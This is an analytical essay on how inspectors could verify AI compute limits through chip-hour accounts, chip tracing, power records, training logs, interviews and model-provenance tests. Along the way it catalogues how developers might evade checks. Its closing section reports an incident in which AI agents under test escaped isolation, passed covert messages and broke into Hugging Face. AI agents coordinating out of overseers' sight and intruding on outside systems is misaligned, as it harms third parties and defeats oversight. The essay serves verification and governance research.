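A developer could log every chip-hour but lie about what the work was. If it recorded a training run as safety research or product testing, the accounts would still balance. Dean and Larsen worry about misclassification partly because it can happen without outright deception, as teams under a cap gradually learn to describe their projects in favourable terms.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider it much worse to let real capabilities work escape than to count harmless work as capabilities work. They suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if officials find them too hard to judge. An inspector could apply the same principle and treat any unverified research job as possible training. This would be hard on an honest company with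 poor records, but it would give the company a reason to keep better ones.

A developer might also divide one large run into several jobs that each look too small to matter. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect this tactic based on what a cloud provider could realistically observe. If they are right that detection is likely feasible, inspectors should add up related jobs before deciding which ones are small enough to skip, and the database's links between jobs would help.

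Somebody must still review the disputed workloads, and there may be millions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours an international agreement to restrict AI training. Its *Summary* of its governance team's 2026 conference papers describes an analysis of more than 20 ways to verify restrictions on AI research. One of the more promising is automated review of code, with human reviewers used only when necessary. Fewer people would then see a company's secrets, although a developer with a copy of the automated reviewer could presumably practise getting code past it.

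Compute can also be correctly labeled as inference and still contribute to training, which causes a different error. A developer can train on what its model writes for customers, either directly or after another model paraphrases it. Dean and Larsen propose flagging such traffic in the database and adding it to the capabilities total. In their example of a company that has not slowed down, this raises the total from 64% to 66%. They also separate internal inference for capabilities from internal inference for safety, so the company cannot count all its rollouts as ordinary use.

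These labels are hardest to check when the company keeps no transcripts. It could, for instance, run rollouts through an account that looks like a customer with a no-retention contract. An auditor can still compare chip-hours with the number of tokens billed. A model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 80 billion operations to process one token, so at 10% utilisation, 10 million H100-hours should produce about 45 trillion tokens. If customers' bills cover only 5 trillion, the company needs to explain the gap of about 40 trillion. Utilisation varies a lot when models generate text, so this check will catch a large discrepancy more reliably than a small one.

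Rented compute can drop out of the accounts. A developer may use another company's data centre, or let somebody else use its own, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported. Each rented chip-hour should therefore appear in the owner's accounts as leased out and in the tenant's as available. If an owner says that it leased out 20 million chip-hours and its tenants report only 12 million, 8 million remain unexplained. Dean and Larsen would also require the company to declare that it is not using outside compute to evade the rules. Lifland adds that a company could use another developer's public model for its research, and none of the chips involved would then appear in its accounts.

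The matching is harder across borders. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, the share was a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss all the remote compute. A new US rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. If the government enforces the rule, which ChinaTalk regards as uncertain, licence applications might give American officials a better idea of who rents which chips. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would produce 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just under the EU threshold. A developer that used two such clusters in different data centres could exceed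 it.

Idle time is perhaps the easiest entry to inflate, because it leaves no output to inspect. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle. For 100,000 H100s, that is 61 million chip-hours a year, enough for 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Accepting the company's estimate unchecked would therefore leave a larger gap than the 6% error. Auditors could check the estimate against power readings, since the chips would use about 43 gigawatt-hours during those hours at full power and very little if switched off. They could also visit at short notice to check whether the spare chips and uninstalled racks are where the company says they are.

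A company can achieve much the same thing by exaggerating how inefficient its declared work was. If a run needed 62.5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, the company could claim that it took 100 million at 25%. This would free 37.5 million chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would not have to change the total or falsely claim that chips were idle. Rerunning a small part of the declared workload on similar hardware would show whether 25% was plausible.

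### Whether totals are enough

Cankaya's draft paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, written at MIRI, proposes a different kind of system, meant for an agreement between rival states. It calls for workload evidence detailed enough for inspectors, in principle, to screen for any governance objective. The argument for such detail is also an objection to relying on totals, because a developer can do important covert work without noticeably changing the totals.

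The objection is right about small runs. The preference training that improved Tülu would take only about 350 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and no balance of a fleet's 876 million chip-hours will ever be precise enough to reveal that. Totals also don't show which data a developer used or whether one model learned from another. A company could accurately report 300 million chip-hours of training and still conceal that some of them went into removing a model's safeguards.

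Totals still limit how much computation a developer could hide. If inspectors verify all but 0.5% of a year's chip-hours on 100,000 H100s, the developer had about 4.4 million chip-hours for anything else. At 40% utilisation, that is only enough for about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. This limit holds whatever the hidden work was, so inspectors do not have to guess its purpose. But it only covers the chips they know about, and more efficient algorithms will let developers do more within the same limit.

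A reader commenting on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong, argued that near-term checks need only produce enough of a signal to raise a warning, rather than verify a workload conclusively. Inspectors could use chip-hour totals this way, asking for detailed evidence when the unaccounted-for remainder is too large or falls in a suspicious place.

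*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes one way to make the detailed evidence less intrusive. The developer keeps the evidence and gives the inspectors only cryptographic commitments to it. The inspectors can later demand a random part of the evidence, which the developer enters into a secure system that discloses an answer in a format both sides have agreed on. That seems better than choosing between totals and details, at least for future work.

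For a developer's earlier years, which such commitments don't cover, inspectors may only be able to account for chip-hours roughly. If a company with 100,000 H100s can document only 70% of its chip-hours for a past year, 263 million remain unexplained, enough for about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Either poor record-keeping or a secret training run larger than any threshold discussed here could easily explain a gap of that size.

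## Finding compute that was never declared

A developer's chip-hour accounts can balance even if it did a training run on a second cluster that it never declared. Investigators therefore need their own estimate of how many chips a developer or state had. They can trace chips from the factory to the buyer, or look for the buildings, electricity and contracts that a large cluster needs.

### Following the chips

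Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a count of fewer than 20 relevant factories. A manufacturer's production and sales records show how many chips exist and who first bought them.

Outsiders have to estimate production when a manufacturer will not share its records. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The top of that range is 2.6 times the bottom. Stockpiles are another source of error. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled memory and dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) before US export controls took effect. TSMC also made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in breach of US rules. An investigator who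 counted only what Chinese factories made in a given year would miss chips that Huawei assembled from those stocks.

Sales records also identify only the first buyer, who may not be the user. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the smuggling that followed is probably the best available test of how well outsiders can trace chips that someone wants to hide.

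Customs records can reveal some undeclared compute, even years later. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data from South-East Asia and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware that US prosecutors, in a single case, accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting to a front company. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since it counted only chips that the documents named. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, reports that some smugglers relabelled their shipments as tea or toys.

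Counting chips on site is more direct, and comparing the count with purchases can expose a gap. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates smuggling into China, allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

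An inspection may not expose smuggling, either. One Chinese appliance company's order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists the 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. Seals and cameras would help inspectors check later that the chips they counted had not been moved.

### How many chips went missing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. A developer with all of them could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation.

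Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing. The researchers reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Their central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000.

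The second method starts with sales on the Chinese grey market. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each, then added chips that buyers might have imported without a middleman. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

The two results are fairly close, but each one's range spans about a factor of ten. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from both, which narrows the final range and raises its median. The real uncertainty may therefore be wider than the published range.

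Other estimates offer less independent support than they seem to, because they share inputs. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives an estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips smuggled to China in 2024. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model in its second method. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

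None of this shows which developer got the chips or what it trained on them. The estimate also leaves out the overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

### From power to a ceiling on compute

A large cluster needs a building, a cooling system and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can show construction and cooling equipment, and archived images let an investigator see when a site appeared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers infrared images particularly promising because they can show the heat chips give off, which is hard to mask. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing.

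Epoch AI also keeps site-by-site estimates for the largest known AI data centres, based on satellite images, permits and company announcements. These help investigators check a declared site, but a developer hiding a cluster would presumably avoid publicity and might put it in an existing building.

Investigators can work out how many chips a site could run from how much power it can supply. For example, a data centre with 100 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment could run about 77,000 H100s, because each needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network.

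100,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.3 kilowatts per chip ≈ 77,000 chips

Running all year at 40% utilisation, those chips could perform:

77,000 × 31.5 million seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The result, about 10^27 FLOP, is a ceiling on what the site could have done, because it assumes that all the power goes to H100s that never stop running. Most data centres don't operate this way. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. A site may also have power but no chips to use it. This is becoming more likely, as CNAS (2026) found that chip production was replacing power as the tightest limit on new AI computing. Even if the building were full of H100s, they might be serving customers rather than training a model.

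The ceiling depends on its assumptions about the chips. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so chips three years newer could do roughly four times as much with the same 100 MW. 60% utilisation and 8-bit training would raise the ceiling to about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP even with H100s. The ceiling also depends on whether the 100 MW covers only the computing equipment or the whole site. If cooling and other overheads take 23 MW, the number of H100s falls to about 59,000.

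Electricity bills narrow the estimate because they show how much electricity the site used. A constant 100 MW load uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If the bills show that the computing equipment used only 400 gigawatt-hours, that electricity could have powered about 308 million H100-hours, enough for 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Utilities often keep billing records for years, so they are one of the better sources on a developer's past. But a site that generates its own power may have no bills.

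### Contracts and accounts

Investigators also need to examine developers' purchases, because developers can rent compute. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted Nvidia AI Chips* describes a contract that Huazhong University of Science and Technology announced in September 2024, under which Beijing Parallel Technology would supply computing services to train and run large AI models. An inspector looking for chips at the university would not have discovered this purchase.

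Public tenders can also reveal hardware. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from thousands of procurement documents, published by the Chinese military over three years, that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. Investigators can search such documents as far back as someone has saved them, but they won't find anything the buyer chose not to publish.

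Company accounts and old interviews can help show how much compute a developer had in earlier years. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces how High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, acquired its computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2023 interview that it had 100 chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and it later spent heavily on two data centres. This information still comes from the company, although Liang gave it to a journalist rather than an inspector.

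Estimating the number of chips from the money spent introduces another error, because prices vary. One smuggler's order of 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 each, while several cases that Epoch AI lists come to about $25,000 per chip at the manufacturer's price. An investigator who found the $120 million payment and assumed the lower price would conclude that the buyer had 4,800 chips, twice the real number.

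### Tracking chips or hunting for data centres

Scher and Thiergart, of MIRI, would concentrate on chips. They doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centres, mainly because a developer can spread a training run over many small ones. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and when they wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW. Twenty such clusters, with 100,000 chips in total, could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year, as much as the 100 MW site in the example above, even if spreading the work out made it 30% more expensive.

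As training becomes more efficient, even smaller clusters matter. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability level falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

They also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what an AI agreement would regulate. A rule requiring states to reveal every data centre above 5 MW would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, most of which would contain no AI chips and some of which run classified government networks. Because there are few chip factories, they are also an obvious place for inspectors to start counting. MIRI repeated the recommendation in 2026.

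Scher and Thiergart's case is convincing for chips that inspectors can follow from the factory, but weaker for chips that companies have already sold, given the smuggling figures. They accept that an international agreement would benefit from monitoring data centres as well, and think that focusing on data centres may be enough for a national regulator dealing with companies that mostly obey the law.

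Wasil and colleagues compare ten verification methods without favouring one, and sort them by whose cooperation each needs. A state can use satellites, customs data, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without the suspect state's permission. Inspections need that state's consent, and chips that report their own location or use need manufacturers to build in the feature. The researchers also give at least one way to evade each method, which suggests how the sources described so far might fail.

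| Evidence | How far back it can reach | How a cheat might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | To the first sale, if the seller kept them | Hide a chip factory |
| Customs data | Years | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| On-site counts | The day of the visit | Hide hardware or doctor logs |
| Satellite and infrared images | As far as the image archive | Build underground or pump heat into a large body of water |
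| Grid and power records | Years, if the utility kept them | Mask the site's consumption or build inside a power plant |
| Contracts and accounts | Years | Buy through shell companies |

Wasil and colleagues argue that combining methods can cover the weaknesses of each. Combining them is most useful when they fail for different reasons. For instance, a shell company might hide a purchase from both a bank and a customs officer, but it would not reduce the cluster's electricity use.

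### The covert project in AI 2040

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described how the United States and China might jointly delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It depends on both countries keeping nearly all AI chips in audited data centres. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, puts the share of chips tracked at 98.5%.

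The scenario's modelling estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the plan's policies competently. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

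That is only 0.25% of the total, but at 40% utilisation it would be enough for about 6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, more than 600 times the EU threshold. The AI Futures Project team still expects such a project to progress slowly, because the monitored developers would have about 200 times as much compute for AI research. This argument holds only if the secret project cannot make up the difference with better algorithms. A commenter replying to the team objected that researchers might well publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. The plan is meant to limit this risk by slowing algorithmic progress while allowing compute to grow.

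It is uncertain whether Plan A could track 98.5% of the world's compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 3% of the world's compute has been smuggled, twice the share that Plan A would leave untracked. The comparison is imperfect because China had no reason to help enforce American export controls, whereas under a deal it could declare the smuggled chips. But a government planning to cheat would presumably leave some of those chips undeclared, and the Americans would not know how many to expect. Plan A's team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. The plan also assumes that there would be only about ten years before countries could build compute that nobody can track.

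### Whistleblowers and intelligence tips

People who have seen a hidden cluster can tell investigators where to look. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to be effective, partly because they can help check many kinds of claims. Intelligence agencies can also recruit sources or intercept messages, but they may be unwilling to show inspectors how they got their information.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people who work for or with a developer can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act. From August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers such reports, forbidding employers to retaliate against the people who make them. A secret training run above 10^25 FLOP would clearly breach the Act, since the developer has to notify the Commission, but a secret cluster might not, because owning chips is not itself a breach.

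Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of that law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A technician who installed servers at an undeclared site would probably have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations.

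Money may also encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds shared $83 million. The programme covers securities law, so it would apply to hidden compute mainly when a company had misled its investors. If developers put compute totals in their financial disclosures, as Dean and Larsen want, people who exposed false totals could qualify for an award.

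These arrangements would do little to help an engineer at a secret state project, because the government could keep the team small and prevent its members from contacting anyone outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person, so that staff do not have to make contact first.

So far, insiders seem to have revealed more about smuggling than about secret training. According to CNAS, Chinese chip sellers have told reporters that they use overseas shell companies and work with several distributors. One start-up founder estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Such people know the market, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate supply to attract customers, and a founder may be repeating what sellers said.

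An informant can also be honest but mistaken. In 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies to evade the chip controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies to try and evade*. The official alleged that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, a version made for the Chinese market. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right, but a witness could easily mistake racks of one chip for racks of the other.

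Informants may lie for a reward, out of a grudge, or to hurt a commercial rival, and governments have acted on bad informants before, notably over Iraq's weapons. Several reports may also come from one source, which makes a weak claim look well supported. Epoch AI faced a milder version of this problem when it could not tell how many of the smuggled chips that journalists saw on sale in China were among those prosecutors had traced from Supermicro.

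A tip is much easier to test if it includes a place and a date. If a former employee says a warehouse held 5,000 H100s in the spring of 2025, investigators can ask the utility whether the building drew about 6 MW that spring and look for new cooling equipment in archived satellite images. If the utility's records show only the electricity use of an ordinary warehouse, that would be strong evidence against the tip, unless the site had its own generators.

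## Reconstructing past training from records and interviews

Once investigators know which chips a developer had, they still have to work out what ran on them, and for past years they must rely mostly on files and people's memories. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) sets out 28 ways governments could check whether developers obey limits on research. Under one, the developers most likely to break the limits would keep records such as meeting notes, code changes and compute workloads, and give them to inspectors on request. Scher thinks this would be easier to arrange than stationing auditors inside companies, but would provide weaker evidence.

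Records can also reveal work too small to show up in chip counts or electricity bills. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Even small projects often leave written records, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

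### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Who started each job, when, and on how many chips | Administrators can edit them, and a job's name may hide its purpose |
| Experiment trackers (software that charts a run's progress) | Settings, crashes, abandoned runs, and how fast the model improved | Researchers can delete runs or use a private account |
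| Checkpoints | The model's size, design and weights at one moment | Anyone can change a file's date |
| Optimiser state | How far a run had got, and how its weights were changing | Developers often delete it to save space |
| Code history | Which methods the developer had, and when they changed | The person saving a change can choose its date |
| Data manifests (lists of the datasets for a run) | What the developer planned to train on | The run may have used something else |
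| Power and network telemetry | When a cluster was busy, and how much its chips communicated | It rarely identifies the model |
| Invoices | Chips rented, data bought and dates of payment | They cover purchases, not use |
| Internal messages | What staff called a project, why they did it and what went wrong | People joke, exaggerate and leave things out |

The optimiser is the part of the training software that decides how much to change each weight. Common optimisers keep two running averages for every weight, and developers usually save these along with a count of the training steps completed. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the weights take up about 0.8 terabytes at 16 bits each, and the averages another 3.2 terabytes at 32 bits each. A developer short of storage may therefore keep only the weights.

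The step count can expose a false declaration. Suppose a developer says it trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The final checkpoint records 500,000 steps, and the code from the same month processes 16 million tokens per step. That makes 8 trillion tokens and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what the developer declared.

A developer that edited a checkpoint's step count would also have to change the earlier checkpoints, the chart in the experiment tracker and the length of the job in the scheduler log. Investigators should therefore link each job to the version of the code it ran, the datasets it read and the checkpoints it wrote. If a job ran for six weeks on thousands of chips and apparently saved nothing, or if a checkpoint has no job that could have produced it, investigators should ask the developer to explain.

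### Building a timeline

Investigators can start a timeline with events that the developer would have had trouble misdating, such as a supplier's chip deliveries, a utility's meter readings, a cloud company's invoices and a model's public release. They can then add the developer's own records and look for conflicts.

For example, a developer declares a run on 8,000 H100s from 1 March to 30 April 2025, or about 11.7 million chip-hours. The utility's readings show that the building's load rose by about 10 megawatts on 10 February, roughly what those chips would need, and stayed there. That leaves 19 days, or 3.6 million chip-hours, outside the declared run. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time.

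The explanation may be innocent, since engineers test new hardware before using it for a long run. Investigators could look in the experiment tracker for anything that began in February, check which code the team was using, and read what the engineers wrote to each other that week. The engineers were probably testing if they complained about slow network cables, but they had started training if they argued over why the model had stopped improving. In that case, investigators would want to know whether the March run continued from the model this training produced.

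Dates in the developer's own files are less reliable. Git, the software most programmers use to track changes to code, lets whoever saves a change set its date. If the developer stored its code with an outside hosting company, that company's log of when the code arrived is better evidence. So are the records of an experiment tracker run by another firm.

### Nuclear archaeology

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with old reactors. A state may declare how much plutonium it made decades ago, when nobody was monitoring the reactor, and inspectors want to check the figure. The methods for doing this are called nuclear archaeology, and they usually involve taking physical samples. While a reactor runs, neutrons gradually change the trace elements in its permanent structure, so the mix of isotopes in a piece of graphite, for instance, shows how much the reactor was used over its lifetime.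 Physicists can then estimate how much plutonium it could have produced.

Samples may be unavailable or too expensive, so inspectors can also use a reactor's operating records. In 2008 North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of these records to support its plutonium declaration, but little is publicly known about the results of the review.

In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) tried the approach on JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators wrote in logbooks by hand at least once an hour. Older instruments recorded their readings on rolls of paper, using about 700 metres in a typical year. Digital recorders gradually replaced these instruments from the early 2000s.

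The researchers picked a week in early 2010, when some instruments still used paper and others had gone digital. The paper rolls recorded the temperature of the cooling water as it entered and left the reactor core. At a steady flow, the difference between these temperatures shows how much heat the reactor is producing. The digital files recorded the current in radiation detectors around the reactor tank, which also rises and falls with the reactor's power. The two measurements depend on different physics and equipment, so someone falsifying the history would have to alter both consistently.

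The records showed six shutdowns on 6 February, and the reactor produced 67.1% of the energy it would have produced at full power all day. For the whole week the figure was 66.9%, equivalent to 4.68 days at full power, or 9.36 megawatt-days at 2 megawatts. If JEEP II had been suitable for producing plutonium, the researchers could have added up the energy released between refuellings and calculated how much plutonium had built up in the fuel.

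Reistad and colleagues concluded that such records contain meaningful information that is difficult to fake. Their example makes this conclusion reasonable, but they analysed one week out of 52 years and did not report an error rate for the method. JEEP II was also an easy case because it was a civilian reactor with a cooperative owner, and its design and routines hardly changed. Even so, the researchers would have struggled to understand some entries without help from an experienced member of staff.

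Much of this applies to AI. An electricity meter and a scheduler log record the same training run by different means, just as the thermometers and radiation detectors monitored the same reactor. Investigators can add up chip-hours as Reistad and colleagues added up energy, and they will need engineers who remember what the entries meant.

If inspectors doubt a reactor's paperwork, they can go back to sampling its structure, and Reistad and colleagues expect that they would. They can't do this at a data centre, which leaves no isotopes. Energy use is also a weaker guide to what a data centre produced than to what a reactor produced, since customer traffic uses electricity too. A developer may replace its chips, software and staff within a few years, whereas JEEP II kept one design for half a century.

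### What finished weights reveal

The model itself is an AI investigator's closest equivalent to a sample of graphite, because training leaves patterns in the weights that may survive after every log is gone.

Investigators can use model weights to test whether one model descends from another. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. If a developer instead fine-tunes an existing model, the new weights stay much closer to the old ones than they would be by chance. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair. Their main tests also give the exact probability of seeing such a similarity by chance. However, these tests rely on assumptions about how the models were trained, and someone could defeat them by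 deliberately rearranging the weights. The researchers designed another test to resist such changes, but it lacks the same mathematical guarantee.

Comparing weights requires a copy of both models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, also from 2025, Ivica Nikolić and colleagues avoided this by comparing only the models' outputs. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs they flagged as related were, and they found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. A larger share of the flagged pairs would be false alarms in an investigation where very few of the models were related. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones.

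A model's memory can also help investigators check the order of its training data, because models tend to remember text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues used this effect to recognise fine-tuned versions of models whose data order was public. They tested more than 40, and in all but six cases the chance of such a match between unrelated models was around one in a hundred million or less. An investigator might use the same effect to test a developer's data log, since a log invented afterwards should not match what the model remembers. Scher mentions an earlier proposal for verifying which data a developer used to train a model, and says such methods need more research before inspectors can rely on them.

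It is much harder to show that a model was trained on one particular text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues found that even a demanding test scored below 0.7 in practical settings. This means roughly that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test would pick the right one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model recites several pages of a book, it was almost certainly trained on them, but possibly as quotations on someone else's website. A model may also have been trained on a book it cannot recite.

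Distillation is also difficult to prove from the finished model. A student model can learn from a teacher model's answers without sharing any of its weights, so comparing weights may find nothing. Investigators can look for phrases the teacher often uses, for its unusual mistakes, or for a student that gives the teacher's name as its own. But the web now contains a lot of text written by popular models, and a developer can train on it by accident. Records from the teacher's owner would be more convincing, particularly if they show that accounts linked to the developer sent millions of systematic queries shortly before the student's training began.

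### Interviews

Interviews can help investigators understand records that outsiders could not interpret alone, and can reveal that records are missing. The best people to interview first are probably those who worked on the training run day to day, such as the engineers who restarted it after crashes, the administrators who allocated chips and the staff who prepared the data. Finance staff will know which contracts covered it. Former employees are especially useful because the company has less influence over them, although some will have left on bad terms. Executives may know why the company approved the run, but are less likely to remember which checkpoint it started from.

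Investigators should interview people separately and before showing them the documents. If three engineers independently remember that a run restarted in March because of a faulty dataset, and the tracker shows a restart on 14 March, the interviews support the record. If they all use the same wording and none can describe anything that went wrong, somebody may have coached them. Small contradictions are normal, since few people can accurately date a crash from two years earlier.

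Investigators should ask questions whose answers they can check. Asking an engineer which clusters she had accounts on, which runs she was on call for and what the team called each model would reveal more than asking whether the company hid any training, which she could simply deny. Investigators can compare her answers with access logs and duty rosters. Any codename she mentions that is missing from the company's declaration is worth following up.

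The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for compulsory access to staff. Scher points out that its inspectors have a right to interview people who work at a facility. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. This could protect the researcher, but it would also put an official in the room who might want the answers kept secret.

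Employers have similar influence. An engineer may have signed a confidentiality agreement, hold shares that the company can cancel, or need the job to stay in the country. If a company lawyer sits beside her during an interview, she will reasonably assume her managers will hear what she said. The whistleblower laws described in the previous section help people who come forward, but people who only answer an inspector's questions need protection too. Investigators could interview many people, including some with nothing important to say, so that managers cannot easily tell who provided a particular fact. Scher suggests asylum for people who expose secret projects and for their families.

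Scher also suggests that companies periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each confirming that no banned research is under way or planned. These statements cost little and would make it awkward for an employee to claim ignorance later, but Scher acknowledges that they would not work against a highly competent adversary. Polygraphs look even less promising. American intelligence agencies use them on their staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher would treat even a weak result as a possible reason to investigate further, which seems risky because an honest engineer might appear deceptive just from being nervous.

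### The outside investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of outsiders reconstructing a developer's recent activity concerns an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. It meant the agents taking the test (copies of a model that could use a computer) to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators who came in afterwards had to work out from a company's files what its computers had done, much as they would if they were looking for a secret training run.

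Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company recognised its own agents. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. The two companies' separate records of the events therefore matched.

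OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, on an outside assessment of how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did the assessment and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They are unusually open about how they worked and what they might have got wrong.

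OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about which models were involved, what they did, and why. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They say they worried that a difficult investigation could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

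The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

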